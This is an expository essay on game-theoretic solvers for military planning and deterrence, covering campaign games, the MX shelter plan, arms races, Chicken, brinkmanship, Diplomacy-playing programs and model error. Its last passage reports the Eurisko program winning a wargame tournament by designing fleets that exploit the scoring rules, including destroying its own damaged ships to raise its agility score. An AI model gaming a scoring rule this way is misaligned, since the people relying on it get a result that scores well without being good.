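Their objectives lie in order along several axes, and a side can attack an objective only if it holds every earlier one on that axis. At each stage, every commander attacks or reinforces one objective. An attack on an unreinforced objective succeeds with probability α. Reinforcement stops an otherwise successful attack with probability ρ, so the attacker's chance of success falls to α(1 − ρ). Each side can see everything, including who holds each objective, except the other side's current orders. The defending coalition loses a fixed amount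 for each objective the enemy holds at each stage, and each stage counts for 10% less than the one before.

To solve the game, the program starts by guessing the value of every possible position. At each position it solves a small matrix game, whose payoffs combine the immediate loss with the guessed values of the positions that might come next. The value of each matrix game becomes the new guess for that position, and the program repeats this until the guesses stop changing. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this method converges.

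The test case is an invasion by air, land and sea of Isthia, a fictional country with a canal. The campaign has 22 objectives and about 4.2 million combinations of who holds what, but McCarthy and colleagues proved that only 51,200 of these can arise. They also sped up the calculation by looking for pure equilibria and discarding orders that could never be better than another. Across five campaigns of different sizes, this cut the running time by 72% on average. For Isthia, it fell by 59%, from almost six hours to about two hours and 24 minutes on one processor core. At that speed, planners could compare dozens of purchases in a week, and each run gives the value from every starting position.

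The investment consists of a squadron of modern fighters and training for Isthia's infantry. The table gives the coalition's expected loss over the whole campaign.

| Starting position | Without investment | With investment | Saving | Saving as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invader holds everything | 59.22 | 59.04 | 0.18 | 0.3% |
| Invader holds 10 objectives | 21.92 | 19.99 | 1.93 | 8.8% |
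| Invader holds 7 objectives | 11.48 | 9.75 | 1.73 | 15.1% |
| Isthia holds everything | 3.75 | 3.30 | 0.45 | 12.0% |

McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the investment is worth more before the invader controls too much. This is true of the percentage saving, but a budget officer divides the absolute saving by the price, and the absolute saving is slightly larger when the invader holds ten objectives than when it holds seven. The values do support the broader claim that the investment helps most while the campaign is still contested and makes almost no difference once it is lost.

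The invader's strategy changes in response to Isthia's investment in training. When the invader starts with ten objectives and Isthia has not invested, the invader's ground commander attacks the southern mountain pass 90.6% of the time. The training makes that pass easier to defend, and the invader switches to the northern end of the canal, attacking it 97.7% of the time. The coalition then has to reinforce the canal in 12.4% of cases, which it never did before. An analyst who assumed the invader's plan would stay the same would have credited the training with saving a pass that the invader was no longer likely to attack.

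The solver takes the effects of the fighters and the training as inputs. McCarthy and colleagues assumed that the squadron cuts the chance of failure in two air attacks by 10% and that the training cuts the invader's chance of success at four objectives by 20%. For a real campaign, experts would have to supply such numbers. The study also treats the two purchases as a package without a price, so it can't show which to buy first.

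### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

Around 1980 the United States considered a weapons purchase that comes close to being a solvable game. Its land-based nuclear missiles stood in silos at known positions, and many American officials expected Soviet missiles to soon be accurate enough to destroy about 90% of them. President Carter proposed hiding 200 new MX missiles, with ten warheads each, among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981), written for Congress, described the plan as a giant shell game. Each missile would move around its own cluster of 23 shelters, and the other shelters would hold 500,000-pound dummies of steel and concrete.

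The best way to play is to choose the shelters at random. If every shelter in a cluster is equally likely to hold the missile, the attacker can do no better than to hit as many different shelters as possible. If the attacker also chooses at random, no hiding place is safer than another. With M missiles, N shelters and W warheads that each destroy their target with probability k, the expected number of surviving missiles is

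S = M(1 − kW/N)

provided there are no more warheads than shelters. Medalia assumed 2,700 Soviet warheads with a reliability of 0.85, which leaves 200(1 − 0.85 × 2700/4600), or about 100 missiles. Against 2,300 warheads, 115 would survive. But if the Soviets learned every location, 200 warheads would leave only 30 missiles, and 400 would leave four or five. Concealment was therefore worth more than another 4,600 shelters, which would have raised the number of survivors from 100 to 150. It was also the part of the plan that engineers could least guarantee, since a missile gives off heat, sound, and magnetic and chemical traces that sensors might learn to detect.

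An attacker's risk depends on how far the outcome could stray from the average. In the RAND study *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, Bennett (1980) computed the probability of each level of destruction for silos, trenches and shelters. If warheads failed independently, the number of surviving missiles would rarely differ from the average of 100 by more than 15. But an error in the estimated reliability of Soviet missiles would affect every warhead at once and could change the total by much more. Bennett concluded that the Soviets would run a very high risk by attacking any of the three systems.

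The formula also gives the marginal value of each component. One more missile in the existing shelters adds 0.5 surviving missiles, about as much as 23 more shelters would, so the planner should buy whichever costs less. These values apply only near the full plan. By September 1981 the leading proposal was a reduced version with half the missiles, 100 in 1,000 shelters. The Soviets could have aimed two warheads at every shelter with 700 left over, and about two missiles would have survived, 98% fewer than under the full plan.

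In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Soule and Davison (1979) found the same threshold in the costs. They estimated that a system with 500 surviving warheads would cost $31 billion. Another 500 surviving warheads would add only about $4 billion, because most of the money goes toward building enough shelters to exhaust the attack.

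But the Soviets could buy more warheads. Medalia cites an estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that without treaty limits they could aim 7,000 warheads at the shelters by 1990. Such an attack would leave about 17 of the 200 missiles. For 100 to survive, the United States would need 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters against 7,000 warheads, or 550 missiles and 12,500 shelters against the 12,000 warheads possible by 1995.

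Soule and Davison estimated the cost of this race. Their baseline had 310 missiles in 5,500 shelters, and the table shows the cost of keeping 1,000 American warheads after different Soviet responses. The last column divides the change in cost by the change in Soviet warheads.

| Soviet response | Soviet warheads | US cost (billions of 1980 dollars) | US cost per added Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
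| None (baseline) | 5,928 | 35 | – |
| New ten-warhead missiles within treaty limits | 8,200 | 41 | $2.6 million |
| More missiles | 9,100 | 45 | $3.2 million |
| More warheads on each missile | 15,000 | 48 | $1.4 million |
| More missiles and more warheads on each | 23,000 | 63 | $1.6 million |

If a Soviet warhead costs more than the figure in the last column, the United States can match each addition for less than the Soviets spend on it. If it costs less, the Soviets can force the United States to outspend them by adding warheads. Dividing an existing missile's load into more, smaller warheads requires no new missiles or silos, so it was probably the Soviets' cheapest option, and answering it would have cost the United States $13 billion. Whether the purchase was sound therefore depended on Soviet prices, which no American solver could calculate from American data.

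The order of moves also favoured the Soviets. They could count the shelters from space and knew how many warheads they had, while the United States had to estimate the Soviet total years before the shelters were ready. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, warned in 1981 that nobody could yet predict the final number of missiles and shelters or the cost.

Supporters of the plan also disputed the payoff. They pointed out that the Soviets would have to use 23 warheads to be sure of hitting one missile carrying ten, so an attack would largely disarm the attacker. Soule and Davison added that even if every MX were lost, the shelters would have drawn warheads away from bombers, submarines and cities. A solver that maximised only the number of surviving missiles would leave out these effects, as well as the possibility that accurate missiles like the MX might make a rival more willing to strike. The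 Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) identified five feasible ways to base the missile, all with serious drawbacks, and concluded that the choice depended largely on how much weight to give each criterion.

President Reagan dropped the shelter plan in October 1981, and Congress later limited deployment to 50 missiles. The value of the next proposal, 500 small mobile missiles, also depended on Soviet forces. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that close to half of the missiles would survive an attack if Soviet forces stayed within treaty-like limits, but fewer than 15% might if those forces grew. Only submarines at sea would be unaffected by that growth, which makes them much easier to value.

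According to Soule and Davison's figures, an agreement that held the Soviets to 3,900 warheads would have reduced the cost of 1,000 surviving American warheads from $35 billion to $27 billion. A budget officer could rank such a treaty alongside the shelters, but would first need a reason to think talks could change what the rival builds.

### Arming because the other side might

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) analyses two governments that decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons. Almost every government would most like neither to arm, but would rather arm than be the only one without the weapons. If each knew this about the other, they could both stay unarmed. But each government knows only its own readiness to arm, called its type, and a few types will arm whatever the other does.

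Fear of those few aggressive governments can lead others to arm. Suppose 1% of possible governments always arm, and each percentage point of risk that the rival will arm leads another 1.5% to do so. The initial 1% risk brings the share that arm to 2.5%. Every government now faces that higher risk, so the share rises to 4.8%, then 8.1%, and after several more steps 100%. An arms race is then certain, even though each government is 99% sure that the other is not an aggressor. If each point of risk led only another 0.5% to arm, the share would stop rising at 2%. The outcome therefore depends much more on how nervous ordinary governments are than on how many aggressive ones there are.

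Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race can be the only equilibrium even when aggressive types are extremely rare, as long as governments are uncertain enough about each other's payoffs. This holds even though every government in their model is rational and reads the evidence correctly.

Baliga and Sjöström argue that talk can be useful here even though promises don't bind anyone and every government wants its rival to stay unarmed. Governments also want to know what the rival will do, and some want this more than others, so they don't all claim to be peaceful. In their example with three types of government, a very tough one will arm regardless, and a normal one will arm only if it is almost sure that the rival will. Both simply want to make the rival less likely to arm, so both send a conciliatory message. A fairly tough government wants above all to match whatever the rival does, so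 it sends a hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt about what the rival will do.

A government that receives a conciliatory message therefore learns that the sender is either normal or very tough. If very tough governments are rare, a normal recipient can safely stay unarmed. In the full model, communication can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. However, there is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages, so talks are not guaranteed to help.

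None of this would appear in a zero-sum model of force design, where neither side has reason to believe a message the other wants it to believe, and the value of negotiating is zero by assumption. Talk also fails in the outer Blotto game above, where each side should buy no matter what the other does. Baliga and Sjöström argue that it fails too in wars where striking first brings a large advantage.

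The historical examples are mixed. Britain proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, and the British decided that trusting Hitler was worth the risk. Hitler did not intend to keep his treaties, and he sent the same conciliatory message that a very tough type of player sends in the model.

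## Why deterrence breaks the solver's guarantee

An arms race leaves both sides poorer, and a nuclear war could destroy them both. A zero-sum game can't represent outcomes in which both sides lose, so the solver's guarantee doesn't cover them. A crisis in which each side has two moves is enough to show how the guarantee fails.

### The crisis game

Suppose a state and its rival, both nuclear-armed, dispute a territory. Each must decide whether to stand firm or yield without knowing what the other will do. If both yield, neither gains anything. If only one stands firm, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both stand firm, they go to war and each loses 10. In the table, the state's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

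| | Rival yields | Rival stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| State yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| State stands firm | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each side's best choice is the opposite of the other's, so the game has two pure equilibria, each with one side standing firm and the other yielding.

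The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that the rival stands firm. The state expects −q from yielding and (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, from standing firm. These are equal at q = 0.1, and the same calculation applies to the rival. In this equilibrium, each side stands firm one time in ten, war breaks out one time in a hundred, and each side expects to lose 0.1.

Suppose each government runs a solver and picks the equilibrium that is best for itself. Both solvers recommend standing firm, and both governments lose 10. Both calculations are correct, since each strategy is part of an equilibrium, but the two strategies come from different equilibria. If each government had picked the equilibrium that favours the other side, both would have yielded and got 0. That outcome is better for both than the mixed equilibrium, although it isn't an equilibrium itself.

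This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, as Zagare and Slantchev point out in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*. Each side's equilibrium strategy guarantees it the value of the game, so any pairing of these strategies gives exactly that value. The crisis game has no such value, and the most the state can guarantee itself is −1, by yielding. The mixed strategy should lose only 0.1 on average, but it loses 1.9 against a rival who always stands firm.

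Treating the crisis as zero-sum to keep the guarantee gives opposite advice depending on whose payoffs analysts use, even though both answers are exact solutions. If they use the state's payoffs and give the rival the opposite, the modeled rival gains 10 from a war in which the state loses 10. That rival always stands firm, so the solver's advice is to yield. If they use the rival's payoffs and give the state the opposite, the modeled state gains whatever the rival loses, so the solver's advice is to stand firm.

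### Choosing and computing an equilibrium

Two governments could avoid a collision by using the same rule to choose an equilibrium. But a rule that treats the two sides alike can't pick either pure equilibrium here, because nothing in the game distinguishes the state from the rival. That leaves only the mixed equilibrium, which is peculiar as advice. Each side stands firm with the probability that makes the other side indifferent between standing firm and backing down, so that probability depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the rival would lose 100 in a war, while the state would still lose 10. The state now stands firm only one time in a hundred, while the rival still does so one time in ten, even though the rival has ten times as much to lose.

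Finding even one equilibrium can also be hard. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that computers can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the number of moves. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for general two-player games. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one.

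Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of such problems, called PPAD, in which a solution always exists, but finding it may require following a path through a network too large to list. A problem is PPAD-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for the whole class. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players, and others soon extended the proof to three. Chen and Deng then proved it for two.

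Accepting a small error doesn't remove the difficulty. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes Aviad Rubinstein's later proof that, under suitable assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an approximate equilibrium once the permitted error is a small enough constant. These results concern the worst case, and many practical games are much easier, including the crisis game, which takes one line of algebra. But a government would want a good equilibrium, and Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. Nobody knows how to solve NP-hard problems quickly in general.

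Learning methods still run on general games, but their results can depend on the starting strategies. Suppose the state and the rival both use regret matching in the crisis game. If the state starts by standing firm with probability 0.3 and the rival with probability 0.05, then from the second round on the state always stands firm and the rival always yields. Swapping the starting probabilities reverses these roles. If both start at 0.5, their average strategies approach the mixed equilibrium.

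Low regret also guarantees less than it does in a zero-sum game. Suppose two programs take turns standing firm, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. They never fight, each earns 0 on average, and neither would have done better with a fixed move, so neither has any regret. But each program's average strategy is to stand firm with probability one half. If two governments each used this strategy, they would go to war in a quarter of crises, because the average strategies don't preserve the turn-taking that kept the programs from fighting.

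### Threats, promises and shared expectations

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that strategists should treat pure conflict, in which the sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would arise only in a war of extermination. In other conflicts, a state wins if it ends up better off by its own values, which it can often do by avoiding damage to both sides. He called deterrence the exploitation of potential force. Deterrence also needs an implied promise of restraint, because a rival that expects to be destroyed whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

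Schelling explained that zero-sum theory doesn't cover threats and promises, because a player who would lose by heeding one can safely ignore it. In the crisis game, a player can't safely ignore what the other has done. If the rival visibly destroys its own ability to yield, the state's best reply is to yield, and the rival gains 1. Having fewer options has helped the rival, which could never happen in a zero-sum game against an equilibrium opponent.

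Such a commitment is hard to make believable. Suppose the rival moves first and stands firm. The state would then rather lose 1 than 10, so an earlier threat to stand firm regardless was empty. Nash's definition allows equilibria that rest on empty threats, as long as nobody challenges them. Zagare and Slantchev describe the standard correction, subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten developed in 1975. It requires every player to choose rationally at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out bluffs that a rational rival would call, but it doesn't single out one equilibrium when both sides move at once.

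Communication can determine which outcome the players reach. In one of Schelling's examples, two parachutists may have to find each other after jumping from a failing aircraft. If one of them had idly remarked that he would head for the highest hill, the other would go there too, even if he hated climbing, because each would know that the other remembered the remark. In a crisis, each government would like its own statement to settle the outcome in this way. If both announce that they will stand firm, the announcements cancel out, and each has a reason to say so whether or not it is true.

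People who can't talk to each other may coordinate on something conspicuous, such as a river or an old border. Schelling called this a focal point. Two armies might both stop at a river because neither can think of anywhere else the other would expect it to stop. Zagare and Slantchev note that many game theorists rejected the idea because focal points depend on the observer and fall outside the mathematics. That is a fair criticism of focal points as theory, but it also reveals a gap in the solver's advice, because a program that has only a payoff table can't use the river's history.

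In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a former British war minister, had thought of conflict and common interest as separable until he read the book. A zero-sum solver also separates them, because its payoffs leave out common interests.

### Brinkmanship with private resolve

If two states both have second-strike forces, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because the other would destroy it in return. Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state can credibly take steps that raise the risk of a war nobody intends, and each side must then decide how much of that risk it will bear.

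Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, turned this into a game. Let w be a state's gain if the other side backs down, s its loss if it backs down itself, and d its loss if the crisis ends in disaster. Running a risk r in order to prevail is worth w(1 − r) − dr, and backing down is worth −s. The state's resolve R is the largest risk at which running it is still at least as good as backing down:

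R = (w + s) / (w + d)

The crisis game's payoffs give an R of 2/11, so each side would accept up to an 18% chance of disaster if it were otherwise certain to win.

In Powell's game, the risk rises for as long as the crisis lasts, and each state decides when to quit. He compares this to an auction in which the higher bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid, because both states have run the same risk by the time the loser quits. If everyone knows which state is more resolute, the less resolute one has no reason to bid, since it would run a risk and lose anyway. Crises therefore occur only when each side is unsure who is more resolute.

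Suppose a state with the crisis-game payoffs can hold on a little longer at a 5% risk of disaster, and will then back down if the rival hasn't. If the rival backs down with probability x, holding on is worth 0.95(2x − 1) − 0.5. Backing down now is worth −1, so holding on is better if x is more than about 0.24. The state's estimate of x tends to fall as the crisis goes on, because the least resolute kinds of rival would already have backed down.

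This uncertainty keeps the risk well below what each side could tolerate. In Powell's main numerical example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of about 1.5%. The risk is greatest when it is least clear which state has more resolve.

Powell's model also changes how to value a weapon. In the missile-defence games discussed earlier, an interceptor reduces the damage from an attack, and the analyst counts that reduction as its benefit. In a brinkmanship game, reducing the damage (d) also raises the state's resolve (R). If a defence halved the damage from war in the crisis game from 10 to 5, the state's resolve would rise from 18% to 33%. Powell concluded that unless a national missile defence was extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States,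 because the government would press its interests harder. A government that cares enough about winning crises could still rationally buy the defence. But a budget analysis that assumed neither the buyer nor its rival would change its behaviour in a crisis would leave out the added danger.

Other versions of the model give different advice. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that a more resolute state may be less likely to prevail, and that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added a trade-off between military power and risk, because the balance of forces played almost no role in the standard model. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) found that the risk of accidental nuclear escalation can be a reason to spend either more or less on conventional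 forces for deterrence. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, modelled the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken that unfolds over time and in which both sides can act. A solver could compute an equilibrium for any of these models, but analysts would still have to decide which one resembled the crisis they faced.

A more basic objection is that Powell's states never choose nuclear war, so the model relies on chance to carry out a punishment that no rational player would. As Zagare and Slantchev recount, Powell accepted in 1987 that this doesn't really solve the credibility problem, and said that his model only exposed a weakness in Schelling's strategy. Zagare and Marc Kilgour proposed an alternative called perfect deterrence theory, in which only the players can carry out threats, and some may prefer retaliating to giving in. They found that mutual deterrence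 can then be rational even when neither side's threat is fully credible. Their theory replaces an assumption about accidents with one about the rival's preferences, which are at least as hard to observe.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

The board game Diplomacy is the best experimental test of these problems. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War and write their orders in secret. Whoever gains a majority of the 34 supply centres wins. One unit can support another's attack, including an ally's, but only if the orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves. The solver's guarantee fails here even though the players' scores always add up to 100%, because any two of the seven can gain at the expense of the others.

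Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). They first tested it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Against top human players, DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, for an average of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. The humans could practise against DORA as much as they liked beforehand. DORA was still far from an equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

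For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new version of DORA and tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would score 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games. The "human-started" program began with networks trained on human games, then trained by self-play.

| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
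|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

Nearly every outsider did badly, including a second DORA that differed only in the random numbers used in training. DORA was therefore not simply weak, since SearchBot would then have done well against it. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that each program had learned its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack, and that these conventions work only among players who share them. As in the crisis game, but on a much larger scale, each program may have learned its part of a good equilibrium, but the parts belong to different equilibria.

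A year later, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described an attempt to teach a program, Diplodocus, the human conventions. Like other programs, Diplodocus trains by self-play with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy, but its reference is a network trained to imitate human players. It treats the other players as a mixture of types, some close to typical human play and others more calculating. The penalty on its own moves is weak, so that it can respond freely to those players.

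Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one unidentified program. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, while DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so the results leave little doubt that Diplodocus did better than DORA against these players, but they don't prove that it is better than the best humans. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

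DORA scored 13% in the seven-player game, which is close to average, although the same method had produced a superhuman player for the two-player version. Self-play has also worked well in six-player poker, where players have little use for allies. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that unlimited computing power would not by itself fix DORA's weakness with seven players. They fixed it by using records of how people play. Governments have very few records of nuclear crises, and none of a crisis that ended in nuclear war between two nuclear powers. Diplomacy also has no outcome that is terrible for everyone, so it can't show how such programs would behave when one exists.

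### A deterrence threshold with no equilibrium

The crisis game has too many equilibria. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) shows that adding deterrence to a military game can also leave the game with no equilibrium. In this model, the attacking troops are deterred and may refuse their general's orders. The paper doesn't model one government deterring another.

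An attacking general and a defending general each divide their troops between two battlefields. Each defending soldier can capture one attacking soldier, and the attacking general takes a battlefield if any soldier gets through. The defending general scores 1 for losing neither battlefield, 0 for losing one, and −1 for losing both. The game between the generals is zero-sum. But before the battle, the attacking troops learn the odds with which each general chooses an allocation, and they all refuse to fight if the average chance of capture exceeds a threshold θ, in which case the defending general scores 1.

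When each general has two soldiers, the defender scores 1 by matching the attacker's division and 0 otherwise. If nobody could refuse to fight, each general would choose each of the three divisions with probability 1/3, and the defender would score 1/3 on average. Let x be the probability that the attacker sends one soldier to each battlefield, and y the probability that the defender does. Otherwise, each general sends both soldiers to one battlefield, with either equally likely. The average chance of capture is then (1 + xy)/2.

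Take θ = 0.6, so the troops refuse to attack if xy is more than 0.2. At the old equilibrium xy is 1/9, and the troops would attack. The defender can raise y to 1, which makes xy equal to 1/3, and the attacking troops refuse. To prevent this, the attacking general has to reduce x to 0.2. The defender's best reply is then never to divide the troops. The attacker's best reply to that is always to divide them, and the defender's best reply is then to do the same. The generals can keep adjusting like this forever. The defender can guarantee a score of 1/3, and the attacker can hold the defender to 0.4, but no pair of strategies closes the gap between those two scores.

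Mott and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists when the threshold is at least 1/2 but less than 2/3. Below 1/2, the defender can always make the attackers refuse, and at 2/3 or above, the old equilibrium survives. The usual existence proof requires each general's payoff to be an average over the possible allocations. It fails here because a tiny change in the odds can push the troops over the threshold and make the payoff jump. If the troops instead see the allocations actually chosen, with or without knowing their own assignments, an equilibrium always exists and linear programming can find it.

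A rival government might also judge a published policy by its overall odds and act only if the danger falls below some threshold. Whether this threshold would create the same gap depends on the rest of the game. An analyst would need to check that an equilibrium exists before using a solver to find one, because an iterative program will produce a strategy when it stops even if none exists.

### A naval standoff with four players

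*Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried, 2020) offers some evidence that solvers can handle games in which all players can lose at once. In the paper's game, a blue ship tries to sail freely through the South China Sea while a red warship, security ship and auxiliary vessel try to stop it. Each player knows its own strength but not the others'. In each round, every player picks one of 7 to 10 actions, and each action adds to a running total of hostility. If blue wins, it gets 100 and each red player gets −100. If red wins, the signs are reversed. If hostility reaches a set threshold, fighting breaks out and all four players get −200.

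Ganzfried's program solves the rounds in order of rising hostility. It uses fictitious play within each round, updates each player's beliefs about the others' strength, and then revises its estimate of what each level of hostility is worth. No theorem guarantees that this process will converge with four players, so Ganzfried tested the result by calculating how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone. The largest possible gain was 0.9, or about 1% of the payoff for a win, in a version of the game with a lower hostility threshold.

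This is a success, but the equilibrium is grim. Blue's expected payoff is −92.8 and each red player's is 9.7. Since every game ends in a blue win, a red win or fighting, these figures imply that the ships fight about 21% of the time. Every action raises hostility, so no player can calm the situation. Ganzfried's test also considers only one player deviating at a time, so it can't show whether another equilibrium has less fighting, or what would happen if the red captains followed a different equilibrium.

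### What other solution methods restore

Game theorists have developed methods for these games, including the Stackelberg model, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. Ganzfried notes that for general two-player games whose payoffs fit in a table, a computer can find the leader's best commitment in polynomial time. Security forces have used such models to randomise patrols and checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, where the police do commit first and an attacker can watch them.

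In the crisis game, a leader who commits to standing firm gains 1, but a weaker commitment also deters the rival. If the leader commits to standing firm with probability p, the rival gets −p by yielding and 1 − 11p by standing firm, so yielding is better for any p above 0.1. With p = 0.2, the leader gains 0.2 on average if the rival yields. If the rival stands firm by mistake, the leader loses 2.8 on average, compared with 10 under the full commitment. A government can therefore use the Stackelberg model to weigh the strength of a threat against the loss if it fails. But the model assumes that the rival sees the commitment, believes it and hasn't made one of its own. Two governments that each see themselves as the leader will both commit to standing firm.

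A correlated equilibrium replaces the leader with a signal that both sides can see. Suppose a trusted mediator tosses a coin and tells one side to stand firm and the other to yield. Neither side gains by disobeying, war never happens, and each side's expected payoff is 0 instead of the mixed equilibrium's −0.1. Linear programming can find correlated equilibria quickly when the payoffs fit in a table. A solver could help diplomats design one, but both governments would have to accept the mediator and obey when told to yield.

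Repeated dealings can also make cooperation rational, because each side can punish the other later. But repetition usually adds equilibria, which makes choosing one harder. Human data, as in Diplodocus, can indicate which equilibrium people tend to play, if the data come from similar people in similar situations.

All these methods need the rival's payoffs as well as the state's own. The 20% threat above works against a rival who would lose 10 in a war, but the threat would have to exceed 50% to work against one who would lose only 2. At 20%, that rival would expect 0.4 from standing firm and −0.2 from yielding, so it would stand firm. The state would then lose 2.8 on average, even though the solver had computed the strategy correctly for the payoffs it was given.

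## When the solved game is not the real one

Errors in the payoffs, moves, information or players can also spoil the solution of a zero-sum game. The table applies the 3/4 plan from the two-target game (guarding the first target three times in four) to five real situations, each of which differs from the model in one respect. The solver would output an expected loss of 0.75 and an exploitability of zero in all five cases, because it computes both figures from the game as written.

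| Real situation | Expected loss under the 3/4 plan | Expected loss under the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| The second target is worth 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| A guard at the first target stops only 80% of attacks there | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| The attacker can see where the guard is | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| There is a third target, worth 2 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| A second attacker strikes at the same time | 1.50 | 1.00 |

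The first two rows are payoff errors, which do limited damage. If no payoff in a zero-sum game is wrong by more than δ, the plan loses at most δ more than calculated, and the best plan for the real game loses at most δ less than that calculated loss. The plan's true exploitability is therefore at most 2δ. In the first row, δ is 1 and the true exploitability is 0.3. No such limit applies when the real game has different moves, information or players. If the third target were worth 100, the 3/4 plan could lose 100, while the best plan would lose 2.9.

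### How errors get into a model

Most of the numbers in a military game come from people. In McCarthy and colleagues' campaign model, wargamers, planners and weapons experts supply the odds of each battle. The model also assumes that an objective's two layers of defence, its garrison and any reinforcements, fail independently. If an attack gets past the first layer 60% of the time and past the second 50% of the time, it succeeds 30% of the time. But if jamming one radar would blind both layers, the true chance of success could be well above 30%.

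Analysts can use physics instead of judgement to estimate some inputs, such as the range of a radar. Engineers can test each component, but nobody can test how thousands of them would work together in a war that hasn't happened.

Moves missing from a model are harder to notice than doubtful numbers. In their introduction, McCarthy and colleagues mention Operation Market Garden, the 1944 operation in which Allied paratroops landed at Dutch bridges far ahead of the ground forces. Such an attack isn't possible in the campaign model, because a side can't skip objectives along an axis. Analysts could allow it by giving the paratroops their own axis, but they would first have to think of doing so.

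Analysts may also consider a move and wrongly rule it out. In 1941 the US Navy did not protect its battleships at Pearl Harbor with torpedo nets, partly because officers thought the harbour was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft. But Japanese engineers had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep for the harbour.

Choosing which moves to include in a simplified game is difficult even when the rules are fully known. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, explain that it is hard to know which moves are needed without solving the full game, which is too big to solve without simplifying it. Their solver therefore adds moves as it runs, which works in poker, where the rules list every legal bet.

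### Searching for a simulator's mistakes

A solver searches for plans that score well in the simulator, but a plan may score well either because it is good or because the simulator's estimate is too high. Suppose that 100 plans are equally good, and that the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the plan with the highest score will appear 0.25 better than it is, compared with 0.15 if there are only ten plans. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. More computing power can make it worse by letting a program compare more plans, and the Stratego simulator in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* runs millions of steps a second.

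An early case involving force structure is the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's entry in the 1981 national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a tabletop wargame in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. His program, Eurisko, tested designs in simulated battles under the published rules, while Lenat discarded the weaker ideas. The resulting fleet, a large number of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to give more weight to fleet agility. Eurisko's new fleet won again by destroying its own damaged ships, which raised its agility score back up.

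These designs were legal and excellent under the rules. A real navy would want to know whether the rules modelled armour and agility accurately, which Eurisko could not check.

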